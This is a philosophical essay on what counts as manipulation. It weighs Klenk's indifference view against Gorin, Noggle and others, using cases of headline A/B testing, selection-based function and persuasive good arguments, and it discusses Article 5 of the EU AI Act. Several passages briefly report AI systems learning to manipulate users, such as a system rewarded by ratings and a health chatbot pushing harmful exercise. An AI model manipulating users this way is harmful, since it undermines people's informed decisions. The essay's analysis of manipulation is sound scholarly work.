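Holding the effect fixed doesn't help with the example that led Klenk to add the second condition. In it, the only way to influence Mr Spock, the supremely logical character from *Star Trek*, is to send him written proofs, which always reveal reasons to him. The first condition depends on what the sender would have done if a proof hadn't revealed reasons to Spock. That is impossible, and philosophers usually count a conditional with an impossible "if" clause as trivially true. So nobody could violate the first condition with Spock, which would mean nobody could manipulate him. Klenk thinks this is wrong because a sender can use a good process for bad purposes.

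The second condition does not exclude an uncaring sender either. Any proof the sender chose would have revealed reasons to Spock, because proofs always do. This holds whether the condition is about the proof the sender actually chose or about any proof they might have chosen. An entirely uncaring sender therefore meets both conditions and, by Klenk's definition, does not manipulate Spock. The second condition is roughly the first turned around, so the same fact makes both trivial.

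The second condition also wrongly counts some people as manipulators. Suppose a doctor works hard on an explanation that only confuses the patient. The method she chose reveals no reasons, so she violates the condition and counts as a manipulator. That contradicts the narrow reading in Klenk's 2023 paper, on which a failed attempt to reveal reasons is not manipulative.

A different second condition could give the right result. Suppose two proofs would both convince Spock, but one shows much more clearly why the conclusion is true. A sender who wanted him to see the reasons would send the clearer proof, while a sender who only wanted to convince him would have no preference. The condition could be that the sender would have switched to a more revealing method if an equally effective one had been available. This would catch the uncaring sender without requiring anyone to imagine a proof that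 reveals nothing. It might also catch senders who are merely lazy.

Klenk's later definition avoids the problem more simply by dropping the conditionals and depending only on what explains the choice. On this definition, someone who sends Spock proofs only because nothing else moves him manipulates him, since they did not choose the proofs in order to reveal reasons. The clinic also manipulates, regardless of how the heart letter works.

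The verdict on Spock may not matter much, though. In a note to the 2023 paper, Klenk imagines a world of omniscient, hyper-rational beings and concedes that whether anyone tries to reveal reasons to them "does not matter at all". Manipulation would still be possible there, but it would have no discernible effect on its targets. He thinks this affects how bad manipulation is, not what counts as manipulation. That is consistent, but it suggests that much of the objection to indifferent senders comes from the risk they pose to people who respond to reasons less reliably than Spock. If the clinic's patients responded only to good reasons, it's hard to see what complaint they would have.

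### From carelessness to indifference

Klenk has changed both the name and the content of his account. In his 2021 article, he called manipulation "careless influence" and defined it by the manipulator's state of mind. The manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether the method reveals any reasons there may be to do so. Klenk later preferred "indifference", because "careless" suggested lazy people rather than schemers like Iago.

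The change in content matters more for the clinic. Its staff may care a great deal about informing patients and still follow a rule of mailing whichever letter brings in the most bookings. Saying that they disregard their patients' reasons would be an exaggeration. But they choose the letter because of the rule, not out of concern for those reasons, and that is enough for manipulation under the later definition. By 2024 Klenk was also describing the sender's purpose in terms of function instead of intention, so that the account could cover recommender systems and other senders with no intentions of their own.

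### Does it count too much?

On this account, many ordinary influences are manipulative. Job applicants pick a suit for the impression it will make, and few shopkeepers choose their words in order to reveal reasons to customers. Klenk accepts that very many economic interactions will count as manipulation, but replies that this is a problem only for someone who assumes that manipulation is bad. Parents often get small children to do things without explaining why, and he suspects that this is frequently permissible. On his view, manipulation is wrong when the norms of a situation call for persuasion, which he thinks explains why parents owe their children more explanation as they grow up.

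The reply is coherent, but it relies mostly on norms to distinguish the cases. The job applicant and the clinic both count as manipulative, and they differ because medical consent calls for persuasion while choosing a suit does not. The ethics of consent therefore explains what the clinic did wrong better than the definition of manipulation does. The encyclopedia entry similarly notes that morally neutral definitions in general leave open why the wrongful cases are wrong.

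Klenk doesn't always keep to the neutral reading either. In the 2023 paper he writes that it is "bad enough that manipulators are not properly motivated", apart from any harm they do. If indifference is a fault in itself, the shopkeeper is at fault too, and the objection applies again. In 2024 he wrote that the danger of classifying generative AI systems as manipulative too broadly remained a key challenge.

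### Finding out why the sender chose

Whether an act counts as manipulation also depends on motives that others may be unable to see. Noggle raised this difficulty about his own account in 1996. To judge whether Smith manipulated Jones by making him angry, an observer must know how angry Smith thought Jones should be, how angry Smith thought Jones already was, and what effect Smith expected to have. Only people close to Smith are likely to know, and they usually have better ways to respond than blame or punishment. Noggle concluded that societies should encourage people to examine their own intentions instead of trying to punish manipulators.

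Klenk thinks his account does better because an investigator can study choices. If a sender could have used a method that revealed reasons and chose one that revealed none, that is evidence of indifference. He suggests that researchers could model such choices causally, though he does not work out a model in the manuscript. The approach is promising for organizations even without one, because they often write down their selection rules. An email telling staff to mail whichever letter gets the most bookings is better evidence than anything an investigator could learn about Mike's feelings that weekend.

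Mixed motives are harder to assess. The staff may have thrown out drafts that gave patients no reason to book, and only then tested the rest. If so, the aim of revealing reasons would partly explain their choice, since it determined which letters could win. Klenk tentatively suggests that this aim need not be the sender's only or even main motive, so long as it is a real cause of the choice and would have led to the same choice in a range of other circumstances. The clinic's actual list counts against its staff, because it included a letter whose main content was that most patients had already booked.

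An investigator would learn most from a trial in which the clearest letter lost. If the staff mailed the winner anyway, they would have shown that they cared more about results than clarity. If the clearest letter won, the staff would have mailed it whichever they cared about more, so the investigator would have to find out what they had planned to do if it lost.

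## Messages selected for effect when nobody intends to manipulate

At the clinic, the people who ran the trial also mailed the winning letter, so an investigator could ask them what they cared about. In many organizations, one person writes the messages and software selects which ones to send, so there may be nobody to ask.

Suppose an editor at a local news site writes four accurate headlines for a story about bus fares:

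- "Council raises bus fares by 4 percent from May"
- "Bus fares to rise for the second year running"
- "What the council's vote means for your commute"
- "Your bus fare is about to change"

The editor thinks all four headlines tell readers something useful and would be happy with any of them. The publishing software shows each one to a quarter of the first 8,000 visitors, then shows the one with the most clicks to everyone else. The editor doesn't know about this test, which is a default setting in a product that a former colleague installed years ago for its spell-checker. The fourth headline gets the most clicks because it leaves out how much the fare will change and in which direction, so readers have to click to find out.

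The editor's motive was to inform people. That explains why the headline exists, but not why it is at the top of the page at noon instead of one of the other three. The explanation for that is its selection history, the actual filtering that led to this message and not another, whatever anyone intended. Motive and selection history can also differ when a cynical editor writes a headline purely for clicks and the software discards it in favor of a plainer one.

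If only motives matter, nobody has manipulated these readers, since the editor meant well and the software has no motives. If it matters how a message was selected, the headline is at least a candidate for manipulation, because it was selected for its effect on readers.

### How selection gives a thing a purpose

On one account of function from the philosophy of biology, the headline could literally be there *for* clicks. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts both pump blood and thump, but animals have hearts because they pump blood, not because they thump. Pumping is therefore the function of hearts, even though nobody designed them.

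Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander later tied function more closely to a history of selection. On their selected-effect theory, the heart's function is to pump because ancestors whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, who inherited similar hearts. The theory also explains how something can fail at its function, since a diseased heart that cannot pump still has that function because of its ancestry.

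Neander's version concerns natural selection, so it would need adjusting to apply to software. Millikan's is more general but requires copying. The headline arguably meets that requirement, since copies appear on screens in the afternoon because copies drew clicks in the morning. On that reading, the headline's function is to draw clicks, whatever the editor wanted. When a visitor scrolls past it, the headline fails at its function, as a diseased heart does when it fails to pump blood.

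Wright's formula is too loose by itself. Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices gas leaking from a hose but passes out from the fumes before he can fix it. The leak persists because it knocks him out, yet nobody would say that this is what the leak is for. The missing condition seems to be competition, since the headline beat three rivals and the leak beat none.

### Crickets and advertisers

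Biologists have used the word "manipulation" for selected effects since 1978, when Richard Dawkins and John Krebs published a chapter on animal signals. Researchers had usually treated these signals as a way of passing on information that benefits both parties. Dawkins and Krebs argued that natural selection favors signals that get other animals to act in the signaler's interest, whether or not they inform anyone. For example, a male cricket sings, and a female walks to his burrow. The argument does not depend on crickets having intentions.

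In 1984 Krebs and Dawkins gave receivers a larger role. Natural selection also favors animals that can predict what others will do from small cues, which they called mind-reading. If a dog bares its teeth before biting, animals that notice and retreat avoid injury. A dog can then benefit from baring its teeth at rivals it would rather not fight, which in turn favors rivals that are harder to scare. Krebs and Dawkins expected this contest to produce loud, repetitive signals, which they compared to human advertising. Where signaler and receiver both gain from the message, they expected quiet signals that take little effort.

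The 1984 argument matters more for the headline, because it shows that a signal can exist because of its effect on receivers and still inform them. If responding to a signal generally harmed receivers, selection would tend to make them stop responding. So the fact that a message was selected for its effect is not enough to show that it misled anyone. But this protection depends on how quickly receivers adapt. Readers learn to distrust coy headlines, but probably more slowly than the software adapts, since it runs a new trial with every story.

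The biological usage doesn't settle the philosophical question either, because it is morally neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that some evolutionary psychologists use "manipulation" more or less as a synonym for influence. In that sense, a teacher who explains fractions manipulates the class, and the clinic manipulates the recipients whichever letter it sends.

### Whether the software can manipulate anyone

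The same entry describes a similar but more powerful algorithm than the headline software. It tries out different content, notifications and layouts on a platform and keeps whatever increases a target behavior, such as buying a product or voting for a candidate. Generating several chatbot replies and sending the one that scores highest, discussed in "Experiments on AI systems optimized to persuade", is similar. Such an algorithm could easily end up with features that people would call manipulative if a designer had picked them deliberately.

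Marcia Baron's account implies that the algorithm cannot manipulate, because it has neither the intention nor the recklessness that she attributes to manipulators. She calls this mental element *mens rea*, the criminal law term for a guilty mind, though she doesn't require manipulators to be aware of their intention. Kate Manne goes further with the example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, and Manne thinks Joan manipulates them even though she has no conscious wish to make them feel that way.

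Someone who thinks manipulation requires intention has to look for a person behind the software. Baron does something like this in reply to Allen Wood, who claims that advertising as an institution manipulates people, in addition to anything particular advertisers do. She prefers to say that the advertisers manipulate people. That is plausible for advertising, but at the news site the only person who chose any words was trying to inform readers.

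Wood holds that manipulation doesn't require a manipulator with a mind, because what matters is how the influence affects people's decisions. In "Manipulative machines", a 2022 chapter in Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson object that this counts too many things as manipulation. In their example, Jane has avoided stepping on cracks in the pavement since childhood, and one day she mistakes a streak of mud for a crack. The mud gives her a false belief and a groundless fear and makes her walk less efficiently, but it would be odd to say that it manipulated her.

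They therefore add the condition that something influences people manipulatively only if its tendency to influence them in that way helps explain why it occurs. The mud's effect on Jane doesn't explain why it looks like a crack. But Facebook's advertising algorithm shows a user an advertisement partly because the user is likely to click on it. Joan also meets the condition, since the tendency of lavish presents to cause guilt helps explain why she gives them. So the condition covers machines without hidden motives as well as people who have them.

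This closely resembles Wright's definition of function and has a similar weakness. Pepp and colleagues apply it to Wood's claim that capitalism manipulates people. They suggest that markets may hide the wider consequences of what people buy partly because this encourages shortsighted purchases, which keep the system going. They admit this story is oversimplified. Even if it were true, the markets' concealment would be more like the gas leak than the headline, unless some more transparent arrangement had lost out to it.

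They discuss the view that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, which the encyclopedia entry credits to them, but the option they find most promising is to ask what a concept of manipulation is useful for and adopt the version that serves those purposes best. On the looser view, people say that a crime scene "suggests" a burglary without supposing that it has a mind, and talk of manipulative algorithms could similarly help people criticize developers and decide what to regulate, even if it is literally false. One purpose of a concept of manipulation is to identify influences that will recur. Cleaning up the mud would protect Jane and probably nobody else, while an algorithm that keeps whatever works will go on using it. Another purpose is regulation, since legal judgments about people's inner states are very fallible, and regulators can more easily examine what keeps an influence in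 place.

Sven Nyholm, in another chapter of the same book, prefers to call the influence of technology "manipulation-like". He follows Baron in treating manipulativeness as a vice, and he doesn't think people can hold current technologies responsible for vices. Their influence can resemble manipulation, just as a robot's smile can resemble an expression of emotion although the robot feels nothing. Nyholm also thinks that technologies can belong to human-machine teams that manipulate people, even if the technology does most of the influencing. This description fits a shop that uses a recommender system to increase impulse buying. It fits the news site only if somebody there wants the clicks, or at least is content to profit from them.

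On Klenk's indifference view, whether the software manipulates depends on whether its function can take the place of a purpose. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), a blog post in line with that view, argues that it can. YouTube's recommender system optimizes for engagement, so its influence on viewers is not accidental, even if nobody intended any particular instance of it. The headline software would then count as manipulative, because nothing in its rule favors headlines that reveal reasons.

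One worry is that software isn't indifferent in the way a person is. Pepp and colleagues observe that a rock also shows no concern for anyone, and that concern can be "insufficient" only where more was called for. Klenk can answer that a rock doesn't optimize for anything. But then the functional version of his view relies mainly on how messages are selected, and calling the software indifferent just describes what its selection rule leaves out.

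The encyclopedia entry also mentions the possibility of blaming a designer who took too little care to keep the system from influencing people manipulatively. This gives regulators someone to hold responsible. But if a designer takes every reasonable precaution and the system still learns to frighten its users, this view has the awkward consequence that nobody has manipulated them. Klenk can still say that the users were manipulated, because his separate account of what happens to the target doesn't require the technology to have intentions.

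All these theorists could agree that the software deserves no blame and that it is no accident readers see the headline that withholds the new fare. They disagree about whether to call this influence manipulation. The case for calling it manipulation is stronger when the aim is to find and stop the influence than when it is to punish someone.

### The teacher who keeps what works

If selecting messages for their effect were enough for manipulation, nearly everyone who communicates would be a manipulator. Comedians drop jokes that get no laughs, and charities reuse the appeals that raised the most money. Teachers are an even harder case for this view. Suppose a math teacher tries three explanations of why dividing by a half doubles a number, each with a different class, and from then on uses the one that worked best. Like the headline, her explanation was chosen for its effect on the people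 who receive it.

Pepp and colleagues can answer this easily, because their condition is necessary but not sufficient. The influence must also be of a manipulative kind, for example by making people's beliefs, desires or emotions worse than they should be, and a good explanation of fractions doesn't do that. This answer is sound, but it adds a test of how the message works on the receiver. A theorist who wants to identify manipulation by selection alone has to distinguish the teacher from the software by what each selected for.

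The teacher's case differs from the software's if she judged her explanations by whether students could solve unfamiliar problems and say why their answers were right, because she then selected for understanding. Charm or fear might get students to accept that dividing by a half doubles a number, but it would not get them to understand why. Selecting for understanding is therefore exempt on principle, since an explanation can pass her test only by helping students see the reason. Selecting for clicks is not, because a reader can click out of curiosity, alarm or well-founded interest, and the software counts every click the same way.

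However, the exemption depends on what she measured. If she kept the explanation after which the most students *said* they understood, she might have selected for a reassuring manner. If she used a quiz of routine problems, the highest-scoring explanation might have been "flip the second number and multiply", which gives students correct answers without showing them why the method works. Few people would call that manipulation, but a teacher who sincerely wants her students to understand can still set up a selection that favors something else. Her motive and the selection history then differ, as they did for the editor.

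Most persuaders select messages that produce a belief or an action, such as a booking at the clinic, and both can come from good reasons or bad ones. "Sound arguments chosen because they work" discusses cases where the selected message happens to give good reasons.

So an account based on selection history has to specify the effect a message was selected for, and it isn't obvious how precisely to do so. Biologists and philosophers have faced the same problem with frogs. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, which in a pond are mostly flies. Roughly, Millikan holds that selection favored the reflex for catching food, and Neander that selection favored it for catching small, dark, moving things. One could likewise say that the software selected the fourth headline for drawing clicks, or for withholding the fare.

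Elliott Sober distinguishes selection *of* from selection *for*. He describes a toy in which balls fall through holes that get smaller at each level, so that only the smallest balls, which all happen to be green, reach the bottom. The toy selects green balls, but it selects *for* smallness, because a ball gets through by its size and not its color. Similarly, the software selected a headline of seven words, but the headline succeeded because it withheld the fare, not because of its length. The software therefore selected for withholding the fare, even though its only criterion was clicks.

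The original click counts would not show this, so somebody would have to study the readers, for example by adding "by 4 percent" to the fourth headline and seeing whether its advantage disappears. A selection history this detailed already includes a fact about how the message works on its receivers, so the two views are less independent than they first appear. A history limited to the fact that the software chose the headline for clicks is easy to establish, but it leaves open whether anything went wrong.

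### Objective or effect in the EU AI Act

The same choice between judging a system by its purpose and judging it by its effects arises in European law. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bars companies from selling or using AI systems that use subliminal techniques, which work outside people's awareness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies when "the objective, or the effect" is to materially distort how a person or group behaves. The distortion must appreciably weaken people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause someone significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

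That is the current wording. An amending regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves this prohibition unchanged. The words "or the effect" date from the original negotiations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission's first proposal covered only systems intended to modify behavior, and that later amendments extended the ban to systems that merely have that effect.

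Yet the word "purposefully" is still in the law, and it is unclear what it adds if an unintended effect is enough. It may describe the techniques, while "objective" and "effect" describe the distortion. Breaking the law would then require using a manipulative technique on purpose, but not intending to distort anyone's decision.

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, read the word, which was already in the draft Act, as requiring intent, but they defined intent by behavior. By their test, a system aims at an outcome if it could have acted otherwise, can recognize when the outcome occurs, predicts that its action will lead there, and benefits from the outcome. They wanted to separate systems that manipulate by chance from systems that do so systematically. The headline software arguably aims at clicks by this test, because it had three alternatives, it counts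 clicks, its trial results serve as a prediction, and its rule rewards clicks. But nothing in it registers whether readers make informed decisions, so it doesn't aim to distort those decisions.

The European Commission interprets "purposefully" more broadly. Its *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* apply the word to techniques that are "designed or objectively aim" to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, even if no human intends this. The guidelines exempt behavior that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. In effect, "purposefully" means something close to "systematically". The Commission's page *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) describes the guidelines as non-binding, so the Court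 of Justice of the European Union could still read the word more narrowly.

The guidelines give two examples of how a system might learn to manipulate without anyone intending it. In the first, developers train the system on people's ratings of its answers, and it learns to manipulate because manipulation earns better ratings. The technique survives because it works on people, as the condition in "Manipulative machines" requires. In the second, the training data contain many manipulative messages. A system that imitates them might produce a guilt trip even though the guilt trip was never selected for its effect on a reader. The guidelines include both examples, so their idea of an objective aim covers more than selection for effect.

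Another example comes close to the view that the designer's lack of care matters most. A company's chatbot, meant to help people live healthily, exploits some users' vulnerabilities and steers them into extreme exercise without rest or water. The ban can apply even though the company never intended this, if serious harm was reasonably likely and the company took no suitable measures to prevent it. The 2026 amendment puts similar reasoning into the law itself, but only for its new bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. Developers may not market a system whose design makes such output foreseeable and reproducible, unless it has adequate safeguards.

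The news site is unlikely to violate Article 5(1)(a), even if its software counts as an AI system, because a vague headline about bus fares wastes only a few seconds of a reader's time, which is far from the significant harm the article requires. Accuracy alone wouldn't protect the site, since the guidelines cite a European court ruling that even accurate information can mislead through its presentation. A tutoring program that kept whichever explanation its students understood best wouldn't violate the article even without the harm requirement, because understanding an explanation doesn't impair anyone's ability to make an informed decision.

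## Sound arguments chosen because they work

The clinic's heart letter may have won because it gave patients a good reason to book, but we can't tell from the booking figures. Philosophers who ask whether people can be manipulated with good reasons avoid this uncertainty by inventing audiences that reason well. Gorin gives two such cases and Klenk gives one.

In Gorin's Global Warming, Candidate Green runs for president only because she wants to cut greenhouse gas emissions sharply. She knows she would lose if she made this her main policy, so she asks polling experts which issues matter most to voters. She decides in advance to adopt whatever positions will help her win, whether or not she agrees with them. She takes the popular side on everything except emissions, argues for it persuasively and wins. Then she aggressively carries out her emissions policies, although most of her voters oppose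 them. Gorin adds that the popular policies might be objectively correct, in which case her arguments led voters to the truth about them.

In his Trust Me, a speaker plans to tell a lie in two months. The lie is so outrageous that the listener would probably not believe it, so the speaker spends the two months earning trust by giving sensible advice, making sound arguments, stating many true things the listener can easily check, and criticizing other people for lying. Just before the two months are up, the speaker has to leave the country for good and never tells the lie.

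Klenk's politician finds that voters care a great deal about protecting the environment. She gives them good arguments for protecting it, and they elect her, but she does not care about the environment at all. Later in the manuscript, Klenk attributes "disgust" for environmental policies to her, which makes it a different case. A politician who merely doesn't care might keep her promises to win again, but one who detests the policies has a motive to drop them.

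Gorin and Klenk think all three speakers manipulate their audiences. If they are right, a manipulator can get people to do what they have good reason to do, and to do it for that reason. Someone who looked only for faults in the audience's reasoning would then miss some manipulation.

### Why good reasons might not be enough

Green would have argued just as well for the opposite policies if the polls had favored them, so her arguments match the best policies more or less by coincidence. Gorin later based his own definition on this idea. He defines manipulation as "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons", a line quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. He adds that such a process need not bypass or subvert anyone's rationality.

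The clock comparison also shows the argument's limits. A stopped clock misleads people who rely on it for the time, but not someone who can see that the sun is overhead. Similarly, Green's willingness to argue for anything matters to voters who treat her support for a policy as evidence that it is good, but much less to those who work through her arguments and find them sound.

Gorin also asks what the listener in Trust Me would think on finding the speaker's journal a year later. He considers it perfectly reasonable for the listener to conclude that the speaker was manipulating them throughout the two months. Most people would probably agree, but we can't tell from their reaction which of the listener's beliefs the speaker manipulated. The discovery doesn't make the speaker's arguments any less sound.

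The political theorist Keith Dowding offers a different reason for condemning Klenk's politician. According to the encyclopedia entry, his ideal conditions for persuasion in a democracy forbid speakers to appeal to reasons they don't accept themselves. That seems too strict. An atheist might remind a Christian employer that the Bible condemns cheating workers of their wages. If the employer knows she is an atheist, she misleads nobody by using a reason that persuades him but not her. The politician's conduct seems objectionable because she lets voters think the reason persuades her too.

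### Dennett's view and a reply

The philosopher Daniel Dennett took nearly the opposite view of rational influence in an essay written for his acceptance of the Erasmus Prize. Influence on a person's decision is not manipulative so long as the person's rationality is involved, according to the summary of Dennett (2012), *Erasmus*, in Kamphorst and Kalis (2014), *Why having one's rationality openly exploited might be considered manipulation*. A passage quoted in a critical blog post, Why Evolution Is True's *Does eroding belief in free will cause cheating?* (2013), suggests why he might think so. Dennett describes "an arms race between persuaders and their targets or intended victims", in which folktales about innocent people taken in by smooth talkers help defend the targets by teaching children to be on their guard. If people can learn to resist persuaders by thinking, then persuaders who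 leave that ability intact do not control them.

On this view, none of the three speakers manipulates anyone into believing the conclusions of their arguments. Voters were free to examine Green's case for the popular policies, and the listener in Trust Me could check everything the speaker said.

Taken literally, though, the view excludes far too many cases of manipulation. Iago needs Othello to reason from the handkerchief to Desdemona's guilt, so Othello's rationality is involved. Kamphorst and Kalis object more generally that many factors affect a person's reasoning without the person noticing, and that someone else can alter those factors and so influence which reasons the person ends up endorsing. They conclude that rationality alone can't distinguish manipulation from other influence.

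Their objection works against the claim that *any* involvement of reason is enough to clear an influence of manipulation. Dennett's defenders could reply that an influence escapes the charge when it engages a person's reason well, by giving good reasons that the person accepts because they are good. Kamphorst and Kalis would presumably answer that no real person's reasoning is free of the factors they have in mind. A patient who reads the heart letter just after a relative's heart attack, for example, will find it more persuasive than one who reads it on an ordinary day. Since such factors always have some bearing, though, their presence can't be what separates Green's speeches from a friend's advice. The difference could be that someone exploited the factors, but Gorin stipulates that Green does nothing to interfere with her voters' reasoning, so if she manipulated her voters, something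 else must explain it.

### What the audience believes about the speaker

A receiver-side theorist can look for that explanation in what the audience believes about the speaker, which the argument doesn't mention. People who hear an argument often form a belief about the person making it as well as about its subject. In all three cases, the audience's belief about the subject is true and held for good reasons, but its belief about the speaker is false, and the speaker encouraged that false belief by arguing well.

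| Case | What the audience correctly believes about the subject | What the audience wrongly believes about the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Global Warming | The popular policies are good ones. | Carrying out those policies is Green's main aim. |
| Trust Me | The advice is sensible and the arguments are sound. | The speaker is an honest friend. |
| Klenk's politician | The environment needs protecting. | She cares about the environment. |

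On this analysis, a speaker can manipulate with good arguments, as Gorin holds, but the manipulation acts on the listener's belief about the speaker. Belohrad and Whitfield similarly propose that manipulators hide their intentions. This analysis, however, requires a hidden aim only in cases like these, so the teenager who nags openly is not a counterexample to it.

Gorin says that Green's voters do what the reasons support, because the policies she argued for are the right ones. But the voters chose a president, and a president does more than carry out the policies in her campaign speeches. Most of them would have seen her plans for emissions as a reason to vote against her. If cutting emissions is also the right policy, there were good objective reasons to elect Green, but the voters still didn't know what they were choosing.

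The story doesn't specify how much Green said about emissions during the campaign. If she published her plans but talked about them less than about popular issues, voters could have found out what she intended, and the charge of manipulation is fairly weak. If she hid her plans, she deceived the voters, and we can object to that without a new theory. The story seems troubling mainly when readers imagine that she hid them.

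In Trust Me, it is less obvious that the listener believes anything false. One judgment that Gorin counts as manipulated is that the speaker doesn't say things the speaker believes to be false, and during those two months this was true. Gorin also argues that the planned lie gave the listener no reason to withhold trust, since the speaker's departure meant that the lie would never be told. He is right that nothing the speaker would go on to say was false, but trusting people also means believing something about what they are like. A house guest who planned to steal the silver but fell ill first was never trustworthy, even though the silver was safe.

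The analysis conflicts with Gorin's view that the good choices the listener made along the way were at least partly the product of manipulation. Cognition and Culture's *Conviction, persuasion and manipulation* distinguishes changing someone's mind by argument, by appealing to their trust in the speaker's knowledge, and by exploiting the way minds process information. The speaker in Trust Me uses argument to gain trust that will later have to persuade the listener by itself. If the listener weighed a piece of advice and followed it because it was sensible, the scheme made no difference to that choice. But if by the sixth week the listener was taking advice without checking it, the scheme had already begun to work, even though the advice was still good.

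With Klenk's politician, what matters is whether the false belief that she cares about the environment influences anyone's vote. Voters who think she will protect it may be right, since she may need their support at the next election. But no campaign promise covers every decision a politician will face. A candidate's concern for the environment is evidence of what she'll do when a new issue comes up or the polls change, and these voters are relying on a concern she doesn't have.

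Now suppose she tells every rally, "I have no personal interest in the environment, but you do, and this is the case for protecting it." The voters no longer believe anything false about her. On the indifference view she still manipulates them, because she chose her arguments for the votes they would bring. But it's hard to see what the voters could complain about. Similarly, jurors know that a defense lawyer would have argued the other side for a different client, yet few people would call a sound closing argument manipulative for that reason. Klenk can say that the candid politician manipulates harmlessly, which fits his view that manipulation isn't always wrong. But if disclosing a motive removes the whole complaint, the complaint was probably about what the audience didn't know.

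The case of James, who argued his cousin Jacques into suicide for an inheritance, is harder for this analysis. If Jacques guessed James's motive and found the arguments convincing anyway, he had no false belief about James, yet many people would still say that James manipulated him. A receiver-side theorist can reply that Jacques was mistaken in thinking that life without God isn't worth living. If that view wasn't a mistake, the theorist has to say that James did something monstrous that wasn't manipulation. That is less strange than it sounds, because trying to bring about a cousin's death for money is wrong whatever the method.

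Some philosophers will object that these cases are deception and not manipulation, because the audience has a false belief about the speaker. Cohen (2023) points out in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* that the boundary between the two is hard to draw because people disagree so much about what both words mean. On the Mistake Account, causing a false belief is one way to manipulate, so Green, the speaker in Trust Me and Klenk's politician can all be manipulators. A theorist who separates deception from manipulation would say they only deceived their audiences. Either way, these examples don't refute the receiver-side view, because each audience has a false belief.

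### Klenk's charge of circularity

Klenk anticipates a version of this answer and argues that it is close to viciously circular. Anyone who holds that manipulators trick people into breaking the norms for belief, desire or emotion has to say which norm the politician's voters break. Klenk suggests "do not act on disingenuous influences". But if disingenuous influence is just manipulation, then to manipulate people is to try to make them break the norm against being manipulated, and nobody could use that definition to tell whether something is manipulation.

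Klenk is right about the norm he suggests, but the theorist doesn't need it. The voters falsely believe that the politician cares about the environment, and this breaks the most ordinary norm for beliefs, that they should be true. Someone can state and check that mistake without using the word "manipulation" or having a theory of it. Similarly, a definition of fraud can mention a buyer's false belief that a painting is a Vermeer without becoming circular.

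Klenk also presents the theorist with a dilemma. Either the voters break a norm that applies to people with full information, which he finds implausible, or the politician breaks a norm, which makes the theory an account of the sender's conduct. The first option is not implausible. Noggle's 1996 account already treats a false belief as less than ideal, however reasonable it was to hold, and Othello would be a victim even if Iago's evidence had been good enough to fool anyone. Noggle's account also requires that the voters' belief fall short by the politician's own standards, and it does, because she knows they are wrong about her.

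Klenk's objection about side effects is a better one. The politician might not mind whether voters think she cares. If they would elect her on her arguments alone, their mistake about her isn't part of her plan, just as customers' poor reasons for eating salad aren't part of the cafeteria manager's. Under Noggle's 1996 definition, she then isn't a manipulator, because she isn't trying to lead anyone astray. Under his 2025 definition, voters who elected her partly because she seemed to care were still manipulated, but those who never thought about her feelings were not, so one speech could have manipulated only some of the people who heard it.

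Another problem with this answer is that nobody can find the fault by studying the audience alone, even though the fault is in the audience. An investigator who knew everything about the voters' minds could list their beliefs about the politician, but would have to learn about the politician herself to know that one of those beliefs was false.

### Twelve proofs with no name on them

A case with an anonymous sender and arguments that readers can check for themselves helps show whether choosing a message for its effect is objectionable in itself. Many people doubt that 0.999…, with the nines going on forever, equals exactly 1. Suppose someone collects twelve correct proofs that it does, tries each on a few hundred doubters, and then sends the one that convinced the most people, unsigned, to ten thousand others.

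One of the proofs starts from the fact that one third is 0.333…, with the threes repeating forever. Three times one third is 1, and three times 0.333… is 0.999…, so 0.999… equals 1. Another uses the gap between 0.999… and 1. Since 0.999… is more than 0.9, the gap is less than 0.1. Since it is also more than 0.99, the gap is less than 0.01, and so on. No positive number is smaller than all of these limits, so the gap is zero.

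Readers who follow either proof have a conclusive reason for what they now believe, and they can check every step without believing anything about the collector. They may assume that somebody thought this the clearest proof, but their belief in the result doesn't rest on that assumption. If they later find out about the trial, they won't have to take back any belief about 0.999…. The listener who finds the journal in Trust Me, by contrast, has to rethink everything they accepted on the speaker's word.

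Someone might still worry about what the winning proof left out. Each of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 is less than 1, and a beginner could take this as evidence that 0.999… is also less than 1. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, uses "rational manipulation" for deliberately withholding a true fact like this so that it won't mislead someone. To set that issue aside, suppose that all twelve proofs mention the fact and explain why it doesn't matter.

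A trial that counts how many people end up convinced could favor the proof that gives less understanding, as a quiz of routine problems might favor "flip and multiply" in the math class. The proof about thirds is short and relies on an equation that most readers learned at school and never questioned. Strictly, a person who doubts that the nines ever reach 1 should also doubt that the threes ever reach one third. The proof about the gap addresses that doubt directly but takes more effort to follow. Readers of the proof about thirds understand less, but they still have a valid argument for a true conclusion.

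Other readers skim and may accept the proof because it looks tidy. Those who do would also have accepted a tidy fallacy, such as the well-known "proof" that 1 equals 2, which hides a division by zero. The trial can't distinguish them from the careful readers. The skimmers are protected only because the collector threw out incorrect proofs before testing the rest. Without that step, the same procedure would send out a fallacy whenever one convinced more people than the correct proofs did. "Experiments on AI systems optimized to persuade" covers how well such systems keep to accurate arguments.

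The check also leads the two sender-side accounts to different conclusions. On Gorin's later definition, the collector probably doesn't manipulate anyone, because the process as a whole tracks reasons and could never have sent out a bad proof. Green's process had no such check, and she would have argued for bad policies if they had been popular. On Klenk's account, the collector manipulated ten thousand people by sending them a correct proof, unless a concern for revealing reasons also explains the choice of that proof.

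### What is left to object to

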